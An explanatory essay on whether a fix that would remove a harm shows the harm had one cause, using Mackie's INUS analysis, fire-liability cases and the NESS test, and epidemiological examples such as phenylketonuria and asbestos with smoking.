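# Does a Fix That Would Remove a Harm Show That the Harm Had Only One Cause?

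## What follows from "fixing this would remove the harm"

A one-fix claim is a claim that if someone fixed X, the whole harm would not happen. An accident investigator may make one about a faulty sensor, a doctor about a virus, and an AI researcher about systems that do not dependably try to do what their operators want. Even a true one-fix claim does not show that X is *the* problem or that work on anything else is wasted, though people who make such claims tend to conclude this. When a harm needs several causes together, removing any one of them prevents it, so one could make the same argument about each cause.

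The harm in such an argument may be one event (this house burned down), a type of event (house fires), or a total risk over a period (the chance that some house in the town burns down this year). A claim that holds for one of these can fail for another.

A necessary condition of a harm is something without which the harm does not occur. The standard example, also used in Swartz's *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (1997), is air, which is necessary for human life. A sufficient condition is something whose presence guarantees the outcome. Air is not sufficient for human life, since some places have air but no people.

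Let X mean "the cause is present" and H mean "the harm occurs". The one-fix claim is then "if not X, then not H", which is equivalent by contraposition to "if H, then X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives an everyday example: if nobody can open a locked door without force unless they use the key, then anyone who opened it without force used the key. Both forms of the claim rule out only the case where the harm occurs without the cause. A true one-fix claim therefore establishes that X is necessary for H, but leaves open whether X is sufficient and whether other things are also necessary.

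Yellow fever shows the gap. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, took the virus to be a necessary condition of the disease but not a sufficient one, since people who have recovered from it are immune and others can acquire immunity artificially. He allowed that further factors might be needed as well. Leaving those aside, and writing Y for "the person lacks immunity", there are four possible cases:

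| X: virus in the bloodstream | Y: no immunity | H: yellow fever |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

In the top row, the person falls ill. Keeping infected mosquitoes away moves that person to the third row, and vaccination moves them to the second. Either measure prevents the disease. In all four rows, there is no yellow fever without the virus, and none without a gap in immunity. The fact that the virus is necessary therefore doesn't show that vaccines are irrelevant. The virus and the missing immunity are joint causes, which means they belong to one group of conditions that produces the harm only when all of them are present.

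The mistake is easier to see in terms of prevention. If X is necessary for a harm, the absence of X is sufficient to prevent it. Keeping the virus out of the body is therefore sufficient to prevent yellow fever, but it isn't necessary, because a vaccinated person stays free of the disease even if the virus gets in. Ordinary speech adds to the confusion. Mackie noted that when people call something "all that's needed", they usually mean that it is sufficient, though the words literally mean that it is the only necessary condition.

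### When the cause and the harm always match

Sometimes the speaker means the stronger claim that the harm happens whenever X is present and never otherwise. Two statements are materially equivalent ("if and only if") when they have the same truth value in every case considered, whatever the reason for the match. If H is equivalent to X, then X is both necessary and sufficient for H, and X may seem to be the only cause. The equivalence fails in the table above because the second row has the virus without the disease. But someone who hasn't seen a case like that could still think the equivalence holds.

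In a population that has no vaccine and has never been exposed to the disease, nobody is immune, so only the first and third rows occur, and virus and illness match perfectly. Missing immunity is still as much a cause as before, but it no longer varies. The same is true of oxygen in house fires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) lists oxygen among the conditions of both a fire started by a short circuit and one started by an arsonist with petrol. Yet no fire investigator reports it, because it was also present in the houses that did not burn.

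Mackie used the term "causal field" for the background assumed in a causal question. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and then a dose of radiation can be the answer. It can also mean "Why did he develop it when other men with the same exposure did not?" Radiation cannot be the answer then, because all the men being compared were exposed to it, but some peculiarity of his constitution might be. Mackie thought it generally arbitrary whether a feature is treated as a possible cause or as part of the field, though it cannot be treated as both at once.

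Experiments have the same limit. In the classic design, the investigator compares two cases that differ in one factor and finds the effect only where that factor is present. If the factors considered include a complete set of causes for the effect, that factor must be part of what produced it. Mackie added that the comparison does not show that the shared factors are irrelevant. So if removing X removes the harm while everything else is held constant, that is good evidence that X is one of the causes, but no evidence that the things held constant were not also causes. Such trials are probably the most common way that honest investigators come to believe a harm had only one cause.

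Equivalence also has no direction. "H if and only if X" and "X if and only if H" are the same statement, whereas effects do not produce their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on conditions distinguishes a reason *why* something is so from a reason for *thinking* that it is so. If John's winning the race means that his friends will celebrate, his victory is the reason why they celebrate. The absence of a party is only a reason for thinking that he lost, since cancelling the party would not make him lose.

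Two things can also correlate because both have the same cause. In an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell, workers in London regularly leave for home after factory hooters sound in Manchester. Silencing the hooters would not keep the Londoners at work, because five o'clock brings about both events. Anyone choosing what to fix needs to know which of these situations they are in, and they cannot learn that from the correlation alone.

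Complicated patterns can reveal more about the direction of causation than simple ones. Baumgartner and Falk show this in *Boolean Difference-Making* with an imaginary city that has power if and only if its wind farm is running and the wind is blowing, or its nuclear plant is running. An observer who knows the state of the plants and the weather can work out whether the city has power, but one who knows only that it has power can't work out which plant supplied it. This asymmetry is a reason to read the causation as running from plants to city. If the city had only the nuclear plant, each fact would determine the other, and the pattern would fit causation in either direction. An observer can therefore learn least about direction from a single cause matched with a single harm, even though that pattern seems to favour a one-cause story most.

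Suppose one person holds that yellow fever occurs exactly when the virus is in the blood, and another holds that it occurs exactly when immunity is missing. Both can be right only if the virus is present in exactly the people who lack immunity, and this is not true across the four rows of the table. The first theory fails for a vaccinated traveller exposed to the virus, because it predicts illness and the traveller stays healthy. The second makes the same mistake about an unprotected person kept away from mosquitoes. Both theories could hold in a restricted range of cases, such as a region where the virus reached exactly the people who lacked immunity, but no observation there could decide between them. The two people could have agreed if each had claimed only that the disease never occurs *without* the factor they favoured.

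Baumgartner and Falk describe a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose that C occurs exactly when A or B does, and E exactly when C or D does. Since C always matches "A or B", E also occurs exactly when A, B or D does. The eight observed combinations fit a chain in which A and B produce C and C produces E, but they also fit an arrangement in which A and B produce C and E separately. Blocking C would stop A and B from leading to E in the chain, but would have no effect on E in the other arrangement. More cases of the same eight kinds would not help to tell the two apart, so the remedy they discuss is to add further factors to the analysis and see whether the connection between C and E persists.

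### Harms that have not happened

So far "if H, then X" has been a material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic, which is false only when H is true and X is false. This reading is useless for a harm that never happens, because H is never true and so the sentence is true whatever X is. In a world that never has a nuclear war, "if there is a nuclear war, a faulty radar caused it" and "if there is a nuclear war, no faulty radar caused it" are both true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the general point that, on this reading, any falsehood is a sufficient condition for every statement and any truth is a necessary condition for every statement, so the sun being made of gas is a necessary condition for elephants having four legs.

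Harms that happen only once raise much the same problem. If a house has caught fire once, and there was a short circuit at the time, then every fire in that house has involved a short circuit. Mackie pointed out that this is automatically true and does not establish that the short circuit was necessary. An investigator who calls it necessary means the counterfactual claim that this house would not have caught fire without it. Mackie treated such a claim as a compressed argument. The argument supposes that there was no short circuit, adds some general truths about how fires start and some facts about this house, and concludes that there was no fire. A speaker may assert the counterfactual without being able to spell out all the added premises, but they have to exist and be true.

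A one-fix claim about a future risk needs the same treatment. It is natural to read it as a claim about an intervention, meaning that if somebody removed X, and everything else ran on as it would after that action, H would not occur. When the harm has never happened, no record of past cases can confirm this directly. The claim has to rest on general knowledge of how such systems behave, and it is only as good as that knowledge. For such a harm, "without X there would be no catastrophe" has substance only as a forecast, though people sometimes present it as a point of logic.

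### Every set must lose a member

The yellow fever table has only one way of falling ill, but most harms have several. A minimal sufficient set is a group of conditions that together produce the harm but would no longer guarantee it if any one were removed. Epidemiologists call such a group a sufficient cause, and engineers call it a minimal cut set. Mackie called a typical member of a set an INUS condition, and wrote the full list of sets for a fire as "ABC or DEF or GHI", and so on. If the harm never occurs without some sufficient condition, which he acknowledged was an assumption, it occurs exactly when at least one set on the list is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on regularity theories uses a formula in which an effect E occurs if and only if C1 and C2 both occur or D1 does. C1 and C2 are joint causes of E, and D1 is an alternative cause.

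If the harm occurs exactly when at least one set of conditions is complete, removing it entirely requires leaving every set incomplete. One intervention may do this alone, or several may do it together. An intervention that removes only one condition can do it alone only if that condition belongs to every set. On Mackie's account, the yellow fever virus is such a condition, because it is part of every route to the disease.

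Suppose the harm is a blackout in the city with two power plants. The city goes dark when the nuclear plant is down and either the wind farm is also down or there is no wind. These two combinations are the minimal sufficient sets. "Nuclear plant down" belongs to both, so the one-fix claim about it is true, and keeping that plant running would prevent the blackouts. Keeping the wind farm in repair would disable only the first set, and a battery that carries a working wind farm through calm weather would disable only the second. Doing both would also end the blackouts, even if the nuclear plant still went down. An official who argued that the nuclear plant was the whole problem because fixing it would be enough would have overlooked this second solution.

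A single intervention can also remove a condition that contributes to several sets at once. In Mackie's cricket example, a wicket-keeper, the fielder who stands behind the batsman, is also a good batsman. He is injured and cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a catch that the wicket-keeper would have taken. Either misfortune alone was enough to lose the match. Neither an equally good replacement batsman nor a better substitute wicket-keeper on its own would have saved the match, but preventing the injury would have, because the injury caused both misfortunes.

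All this assumes that adding a cause never prevents the harm. An absence can be one of the conditions without violating this assumption. Mackie counts the lack of a suitably placed sprinkler among the conditions of a fire, and installing a sprinkler simply removes that condition. But the assumption can fail when a factor's presence belongs to one set and its absence to another. Mackie discusses two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent other members of the gang if these two had not committed the crime. Arresting them beforehand breaks the set they belong to but completes the set in which the substitutes act. In such cases, one has to check both which existing sets an intervention would break and which sets would be complete after it.

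### What counts as the harm

The number of minimal sufficient sets depends on how one describes the harm. A broad description includes more ways the harm can happen. Blackouts in the imaginary city had only two minimal sufficient sets because the example left out fallen power lines. If they are included, the one-fix claim about the nuclear plant becomes false. A narrow description can have the opposite effect, and can even make the claim true by definition. Preventing electrical faults would prevent every electrical fire, for example, but the house may still burn down because of a cigarette. Mackie saw that the statement about yellow fever might look like a trick of this kind, and he answered that one can identify the virus and the disease independently of each other. That is a fair test of any one-fix claim. If the speaker cannot describe the harm without mentioning the proposed cause, the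 claim gives no information about what to fix.

What follows from "fixing this would remove the harm" also depends on whether the harm is a single event, a type of event or a total risk. Eating sweets causes tooth decay, but teeth can also decay without them, so sweets are not necessary for decay in general. They may still have been necessary in one person's case. Call a set of causes complete if together they are enough to produce decay. If the only complete set included sweets, that person's teeth would have stayed sound without them. For a single past event, only the sets that were complete on that occasion count. For a type of event, every set that can become complete counts. For a total risk, how often each set becomes complete also matters. A fix that misses some sets leaves a residual risk, the probability of the harm that remains after the intervention.

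Invented figures for the city show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the nuclear plant is down on 10 per cent of days, the wind farm is down on 20 per cent, and the wind fails on 30 per cent, each independently of the others. Blackouts then occur on 4.4 per cent of days.

| Intervention | Blackout days in an average year |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Keep the wind farm in repair | 11 |
| Add a battery for calm days | 7 |
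| Repairs and battery together | 0 |
| Keep the nuclear plant running | 0 |

Repairing the wind farm would have prevented the blackout on one windy Tuesday, when the farm was out of service, but the same repair would leave about two thirds of the year's blackouts in place. On a calm day with both plants out of service, the blackout is overdetermined because both sets are complete at once, and repairing the wind farm would have changed nothing. If each measure were used alone, the nuclear plant would cut the yearly total by 100 per cent, the battery by about 55 per cent and the repairs by about 32 per cent. These cuts add up to far more than 100 per cent, and the attributable fractions that epidemiologists calculate for diseases can do the same.

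## A short circuit, and two fires that merge

Fire investigators usually name a cause rather than list a set of conditions. In Mackie's main example, a house catches fire and experts conclude that an electrical short circuit at a certain place caused it. Mackie asked what they could mean by this. They know that a short circuit somewhere else, or an overturned oil stove, could also have started a fire, so they don't mean that a short circuit at that place was necessary for a fire in this house. They also don't mean that it was sufficient, because it would not have started a fire if there had been nothing flammable nearby or if there had been an efficient sprinkler at the right spot.

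Mackie answered that the short circuit belonged to a minimal sufficient set of conditions, along with the inflammable material, the lack of a sprinkler and no doubt many others. Without the short circuit, the rest of the set would not have started a fire. But the set was not necessary, because the fire could have started in other ways. The short circuit was therefore an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, or an INUS condition for short. The inflammable material, the missing sprinkler and the oxygen in the air were INUS conditions too. Arson would have involved a different sufficient set, such as a person with petrol and matches, a way into the house, and nobody there to stop them.

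Someone who says that the short circuit caused this fire is then making four claims: that a short circuit can complete such a set, that one happened, that the other members of its set were present, and that no set without it was complete at the time. Mackie thought this matched how experts work, since they trace the course of the fire and look for signs of any other origin. Anyone who disputes their finding has to dispute one of these claims.

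By the fourth claim, no other set was complete, so sound wiring would have prevented this fire, though it would not prevent fires that start without electricity. The table compares rewiring with other measures, assuming each works as intended and the stove stands well away from the faulty wire.

| Measure | This short circuit | Short circuit in another room | Overturned oil stove | Arson in another room |
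|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the one faulty wire | prevents fire | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Clear away the material beside it | prevents fire | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Rewire the whole house | prevents fire | prevents fire | no effect | no effect |
| Put sprinklers in every room | prevents fire | prevents fire | prevents fire | prevents fire, unless the arsonist disables them |

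Any of the four fixes would have prevented the fire that happened, so a one-fix claim about each is true of that fire. But they differ greatly in how many of the fires the house might have in future they would prevent. The sprinklers would prevent the most, though few people would name the lack of sprinklers as the cause of this fire.

### Why people still name the short circuit

People who call the short circuit "the cause" pick one member of the set. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that people look for a deliberate human act or something abnormal, and treat the rest as mere conditions. Oxygen and furniture are in the house every day, but a short circuit is not. The choice therefore depends on the setting. Hart and Honoré saw nothing odd in calling oxygen the cause of a fire in a factory that keeps oxygen out of part of a manufacturing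 process.

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued that people pick as the cause the condition they can control. When a car skids on a bend and overturns, the driver blames cornering too fast, the surveyor in charge of the road blames its surface or camber, and the manufacturer blames the car's design. Collingwood considers these answers compatible, because what counts as the cause depends on who has to act. Likewise, an electrician would name the short circuit, and an official who can require sprinklers has reason to name their absence.

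Mackie was more sceptical and thought it "quite arbitrary" to call one member of a set the main cause and another secondary. Hart and Honoré, as the philosopher Lipton describes their view, held that the distinction between causes and mere conditions often has a basis in fact and is not just legal policy. They may well be right that short circuits are in fact abnormal, but how often short circuits happen has no bearing on whether this fire also needed the material beside the wire.

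In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) distinguish causation from responsibility. Suppose one person carelessly leaves a log in the road and another is driving too fast to stop before hitting it. They find it plausible that people decide which act was "the cause" by consulting their views about who was responsible. But whether each act was causally relevant can still be a matter of fact. The law can also excuse someone whose act was a cause. In another of their examples, a stone thrown recklessly knocks a bird into a smokestack, the burning bird sets off a fireworks factory, and the explosion shakes a flowerpot onto someone's head ten blocks away. The throw was one of the causes of the injury, but the thrower would escape liability because nobody could have foreseen it.

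In the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920), a landowner claimed that sparks from a railway's engine had started a bog fire that later spread and burned his property. The railway blamed a severe drought and a wind that briefly reached 76 miles an hour. The court replied that neither the drought nor the wind could have destroyed the property without the fire. It was willing to suppose that the weather was also a cause, but held that this would not excuse the railway. The weather and the fire were joint causes, so blaming the weather did not rule out the fire as a cause.

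Investigators can identify one cause of a fire while knowing very little about the other conditions in its set. Mackie compared this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is. If the experts' report mentions only the short circuit, that does not show that nothing else contributed.

### When either fire was enough

Mackie's fourth claim requires that no other set was complete, but sometimes another set was. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co.* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, and a second fire, of unknown origin, was burning to the northwest. The two met 940 feet north of the property, and the united fire destroyed it. The court accepted that either fire alone would have destroyed the property, so the loss was overdetermined.

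Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, a defendant's conduct is a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The railway's fire and the northwest fire would each have burned the property without the other, so by this test neither was a cause, even though the property would have survived if there had been no fire at all.

Mackie's analysis gives no better answer. He considered a case in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into the same spot. Neither the lightning nor the cigarette was necessary, and he could say only that the fire needed one or the other. He did not see this as a flaw in his analysis, because people do hesitate to say that either one caused the fire. He thought ordinary usage leaves us free to adopt a rule for such cases.

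Courts have to adopt one, since somebody must bear the loss. The Wisconsin court made the railway pay for all of it. It reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. An earlier Wisconsin decision, *Cook* (1898), had excused a railway where the other fire had no known responsible origin. In *Kingston* the court declined to follow *Cook*, because it was morally certain that some person had started the northwest fire. It would still excuse a railway that proved its fire had merged with one started by lightning, and perhaps one that proved a far larger blaze had absorbed its fire.

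The allowance for lightning is hard to defend as a view about causation, though it makes more sense as a rule about who should pay. Flames burn a house the same way whether a person or lightning started them, so if the railway's fire was a cause in one case, it was a cause in the other. The Minnesota court in *Anderson* had already refused to excuse a railway merely because no one was responsible for the other fire, though it doubted that the evidence in its own case raised the issue. The size of the other fire, unlike its origin, may bear on whether the smaller fire contributed anything.

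The trial judge in *Anderson* had told the jury to ask whether the bog fire was a "material or substantial" factor in the damage. That instruction avoids the result of the but-for test without explaining how to tell whether a factor is substantial. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes with approval another scholar's remark that the substantial factor test is "not so much a test as an incantation".

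### The NESS test

According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in 1985, building on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions that were actually present. The test applies to *Kingston* as follows.

1. List the conditions that were present. They include the railway's fire, the northwest fire, fuel leading up to the property, a property that could burn, and nobody able to stop the flames.
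2. Choose a set that includes the railway's fire and leaves out the northwest fire. This set was enough to destroy the property, because the railway's fire would have done so alone.
3. Take the railway's fire out of that set. The remaining conditions do not burn anything down. The railway's fire was therefore necessary to the set, and it counts as a cause.
4. Do the same with a set that includes only the northwest fire. It counts as a cause too.

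This test differs from the but-for test in its second step. Leaving the northwest fire out of the set means asking whether the other facts were enough by themselves, given the laws of nature, rather than imagining a world without the fire. A set containing both fires would also be sufficient, but neither fire would be necessary to it. That doesn't matter, because the test requires only one suitable set.

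The test can also handle contributions too small to do the harm alone. Fumerton and Kress mention a case that Wright would count as overdetermination, in which five people each put one drop of poison in someone's coffee and three drops are enough to kill. Any drop forms a sufficient set with two of the others, and those two would not be enough without it, so each drop counts as a cause. None counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the other four drops would still have killed the person.

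Weigand objects to this kind of result. He argues that the "causal set" in the Third Restatement, an influential American summary of tort law, could lead courts to find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it. Each drop of poison fits that description. It is reasonable to worry about how far liability would then extend, especially for people who contributed very little. But if the objection is about causation itself, it implies that the victim died of poison and that no poisoner contributed to the death, which is much harder to accept.

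A defender of the but-for test might instead describe the harm in more detail. Fumerton and Kress imagine that Jones drinks tea containing a poison with no antidote, and that a bullet and the poison take fatal effect at the same moment. One could say that without the bullet he would have died a *different* death. They think this reply deserves exploration. But at this level of detail, almost anything becomes a cause. A guest who moved a chair the night before a house fire would count as a cause of it, because the fire would have been slightly different had the chair not been moved. The owner in *Kingston* was suing over the loss of his property, and that loss would have been the same with either fire alone.

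Fumerton and Kress also found a loophole that the NESS test shares with Mackie's definition. Let N be a complete set of conditions for a fire in someone's basement, and suppose that the owner is wearing a blue shirt. The contrived condition "either the owner is not wearing a blue shirt, or N" is then true, but it doesn't guarantee a fire by itself. It does guarantee one when combined with the fact that the owner is wearing a blue shirt, so the shirt becomes a necessary element of a sufficient set. Their remedy is to exclude any set whose other members contain something already sufficient for the fire, even as one half of an "either–or". This argument is unlikely to come up in court, but the test needs some such restriction if it is to serve as a definition.

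Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly accept it once they know of it. But Wright is the test's author, and Weigand's article is evidence that the dispute continues.

### A fire that arrives too late

The most serious objection concerns preemption, in which one cause produces the harm before another can. The landowner's account in *Anderson* is an example. He said that the bog fire started in August 1918, smouldered until 12 October and then burned his property shortly before one of the great fires of that day arrived. If he was right, the great fire, the wind and the dry land in its path were together enough to guarantee that the property would be gone by the end of the day, and the wind and dry land were not enough without the fire. The great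 fire therefore seems to pass the NESS test, even though the property had burned before that fire arrived.

Fumerton and Kress argue that the test cannot handle all such cases if "sufficient" means only that the outcome follows from the conditions and the laws of nature. Laws in this broad sense can also connect things that do not cause one another, such as a rapid fall in the barometer and the storm that follows.

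The answer is to require *causal* sufficiency, which Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, says underlies the test. On this view, the set must contain everything the process needs at each stage, and all of it must actually have been present. The great fire could burn the landowner's property only if something there was still unburned when it arrived. Nothing was, so only the bog fire's set was complete.

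Mackie handled a medical example in much the same way. A man's state at four o'clock guarantees that he will have a stroke at 4.55 and die at five. At 4.50 he has an unrelated heart attack, which kills him at five. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, it removed a condition in the stroke's set, so only the heart attack's set was complete.

Fumerton and Kress reply that this answer may be circular, because a definition of "cause" that relies on causal sufficiency seems to use the idea it was meant to explain. Whether it does depends on whether one can understand causal laws without first understanding particular cases of causation. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, treats particular cases as instances of causal laws, against the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who holds that people simply recognise causation when they see it. Circularity is a problem for anyone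 who wants a definition, but it matters much less to an investigator, who can find out whether a house was still standing when a fire reached it without defining "cause".

Fumerton and Kress also point out that the test seems to presuppose a deterministic world. If a spark only makes a fire more likely, no set that includes the spark guarantees the fire, and it is unclear how to apply the test.

### When a fix achieves nothing

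Suppose the owner in *Kingston* could have cut a firebreak across the path of either fire before they met. Stopping only the railway's fire or only the northwest fire would not have saved the property, but stopping both would have. Someone who considered the firebreaks one at a time would call each one useless, and might conclude that neither fire had anything to do with the loss.

This is the one-fix mistake in reverse. If the harm happens even after someone removes X, that shows at most that some set without X was complete, or became complete once X was gone. Finding out whether X's own set was also complete requires tracing what happened. The man in Mackie's example died of the heart attack, even though preventing it would not have kept him alive past five o'clock, because the stroke would then have killed him.

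The value of a fix can also depend on what other people have already done. A firebreak against the railway's fire is useless alone, but it prevents the damage if there is already one against the northwest fire. With the poisoned coffee, removing one or two drops doesn't save the victim. Removing a third does, but only because the first two are already gone. An investigator who tested the five drops one at a time, putting each back before removing the next, would find that none of them made any difference.

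## Phenylketonuria, and lung cancer in asbestos workers who smoke

Doctors can seldom trace a chronic disease back to where it started, so epidemiologists compare how often different groups of people fall ill. In 1957 Abraham Lilienfeld proposed that a factor is a cause of a disease if the disease becomes less common when exposure to the factor does. *Educational note*, a short article on types of causes, points out that this definition deals with single causes. Under Lilienfeld's definition, the virus and the missing immunity are each a cause of yellow fever, but the definition doesn't show that the two work together.

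In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a model that represents each minimal sufficient set as a pie and each condition in the set as a slice, or component cause. The disease begins when somebody has every slice of at least one pie. Most slices are what Mackie called INUS conditions. A factor that appears in every pie is a necessary cause, like the yellow fever virus. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the tuberculosis bacterium as another example.

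The causes in a pie need not occur at the same time. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe someone whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance. Many years later that person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice belong to the same pie, along with the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail.

### A genetic disease that a diet prevents

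People with phenylketonuria (PKU) inherit, from both parents, a faulty gene for the enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid in almost all foods that contain protein. If a baby with PKU eats normally, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. A baby with a working enzyme can eat the same food safely, and a baby with PKU who gets very little phenylalanine escapes most of the damage. The faulty gene and the food are therefore joint causes of the brain damage.

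Newborn screening makes use of this. A nurse takes a few drops of blood from the baby's heel, a laboratory measures the phenylalanine, and an affected baby starts a special diet within weeks. Children who would otherwise have had a severe intellectual disability generally grow up with intelligence in the normal range, which makes the diet one of the closest things in medicine to a single fix that removes a harm.

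The diet leaves some risk. It does not repair the enzyme, so people with PKU have to restrict protein for life. Those who relax the diet as teenagers or adults can develop problems with attention and mood. Even people who started early tend to do slightly worse than others on tests of attention and planning. The diet also cannot undo damage from before it began.

Much the same damage can also have other causes. A few babies with high phenylalanine have a normal enzyme but lack a substance that the enzyme needs to work. The brain also needs that substance for other purposes, so the diet alone does not protect them. If a woman with PKU has high phenylalanine during pregnancy, it can harm the fetus even if the child has not inherited the disease. Changing the mother's diet before and during the pregnancy would have helped, but screening the child after birth comes too late.

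Rothman and Greenland observe that many people consider PKU purely genetic even though the right diet can prevent the disability. The diet works by removing one necessary cause of the damage, phenylalanine. The gene is still just as necessary, so the diet's success doesn't make PKU any less genetic.

Rothman and Greenland use an example from poultry farming to explain how people come to disagree about such cases. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees the trait in only one strain, and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that the trait comes from the feed. Each farmer has noticed the cause that varies on their own farm. Rothman and Greenland say there is no reasonable way to attribute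 part of the causation to genes and part to environment.

PKU looks wholly genetic where every child eats ordinary food, just as yellow fever seems to depend on the virus alone where nobody is immune. Where every newborn is tested for PKU, the damage that remains often looks like a failure of diet. Rothman and Greenland point out that the measured strength of any cause depends on the prevalence of the causes that act with it.

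If we must use percentages, the gene and the phenylalanine each get 100 per cent, because removing either would prevent all the cases that need both. *The causal pie model* gives the example of a household light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a power source. Each of these five is fully responsible for the light being on, which adds up to "500% causality".

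### The insulation workers

Many different combinations of causes can produce lung cancer, and most of the causes in them are unknown. For a few years, though, it looked as if asbestos might cause lung cancer only in combination with smoking. A study published in 1968 covered 370 insulation workers, who were exposed to asbestos dust at work. Of the 283 cigarette smokers, 24 died of lung cancer in a little over four years, compared with about three expected from ordinary death rates for smokers. None of the 87 men who had never smoked regularly, or who smoked only pipes or cigars, developed the disease.

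Those figures fit the one-fix claim that insulation workers would not get lung cancer if none of them smoked. Hammond and Selikoff (1972) wrote, more cautiously, that nobody had established an increased risk of lung cancer among non-smokers in the trade. They also said that dust levels would have to come down even if every worker gave up smoking, because non-smoking insulators were at risk of dying of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that has no link with smoking. The one-fix claim could look plausible only because it defined the harm as lung cancer rather than as death from asbestos.

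The claim turned out to be false even for lung cancer. Eighty-seven men were too few to reveal the risk. At the death rate that a larger study later found for non-smoking insulators, a group of that size would have, on average, about 0.2 lung cancer deaths in four years.

Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published that larger study in 1979. They followed 17,800 members of the insulation workers' union in the United States and Canada from the start of 1967 to the end of 1976. In a companion analysis, *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers*, Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman counted 2,271 deaths and found little increase in cancer deaths until 15 to 19 years after a man started the work. The comparison by smoking habit used men who had started at least 20 years earlier. The researchers knew the smoking histories of 8,220 of them, of whom 6,841 had smoked cigarettes regularly and 891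 had never smoked regularly.

For men without asbestos exposure, the researchers used the American Cancer Society's survey of a million people. They chose 73,763 white men who resembled the insulators: none had gone beyond high school, none were farmers, and all had worked with dust, fumes, chemicals or similar hazards. Their follow-up ended in 1972, so the researchers adjusted their rates upwards to allow for the later national rise in lung cancer.

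Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) reprints the resulting death rates in its teaching material. The rates are standardised for age and based on death certificates. A person-year is one person followed for one year. The last column compares each group with the workers who had both exposures.

| Exposure | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 person-years | Reduction compared with both exposures |
|---|---|---|
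| Asbestos and smoking | 602 | – |
| Smoking only | 123 | 80% |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 90% |
| Neither | 11 | 98% |

If the groups are otherwise alike, the table shows what each fix would do for workers who have both exposures. If they had never smoked, their rate would have been 58 instead of 602, so smoking's attributable fraction is 544 out of 602, or 90 per cent. If they had never worked with asbestos, their rate would have been 123, so asbestos's attributable fraction is 479 out of 602, or 80 per cent.

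The asbestos-only rate is uncertain because it is based on few deaths. Of the 891 men who had never smoked regularly, four had lung cancer on their death certificates, against 0.7 expected, and a review of all the medical evidence found one more. But even if the true rate were twice as high, smoking's share would still be 81 per cent.

### Why 90 and 80 can both be right

The two shares add up to 170 per cent because many of the deaths needed both exposures, and each share counts those deaths in full. If neither exposure ever protects anyone and no worker completes two kinds of pie at once, the 602 deaths can be divided by the kind of pie that produced them. Pies that contain neither exposure account for 11, the rate among men with neither. Pies that contain only smoking account for 112, and pies that contain only asbestos account for 47. The remaining 432 deaths come from pies that contain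 both.

| Exposures in the pie | Deaths per 100,000 person-years | Prevented if the men had never smoked | Prevented if they had avoided asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking, not asbestos | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| Asbestos, not smoking | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Both | 432 | 432 | 432 |
| Total | 602 | 544 | 479 |

The 432 deaths appear in both of the last two columns. Neither column reaches 602, because each fix leaves some pies intact. Men who never smoked can still complete the pies that contain asbestos but not smoking and the pies that contain neither, which account for the remaining rate of 58. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review of the evidence, divides the risk in the same way. It takes the total as 53 times the risk of an unexposed non-smoker and assigns 1 part to background causes, 10 to smoking, 4 to asbestos and 38 to the interaction.

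People who expect shares to add up to 100 per cent can make serious mistakes. In the 1970s scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and argued that far less than 40 per cent was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that each case has a single cause. The estimate may well have been too high for other reasons, but subtracting the shares of other causes from 100 per cent cannot show that it was.

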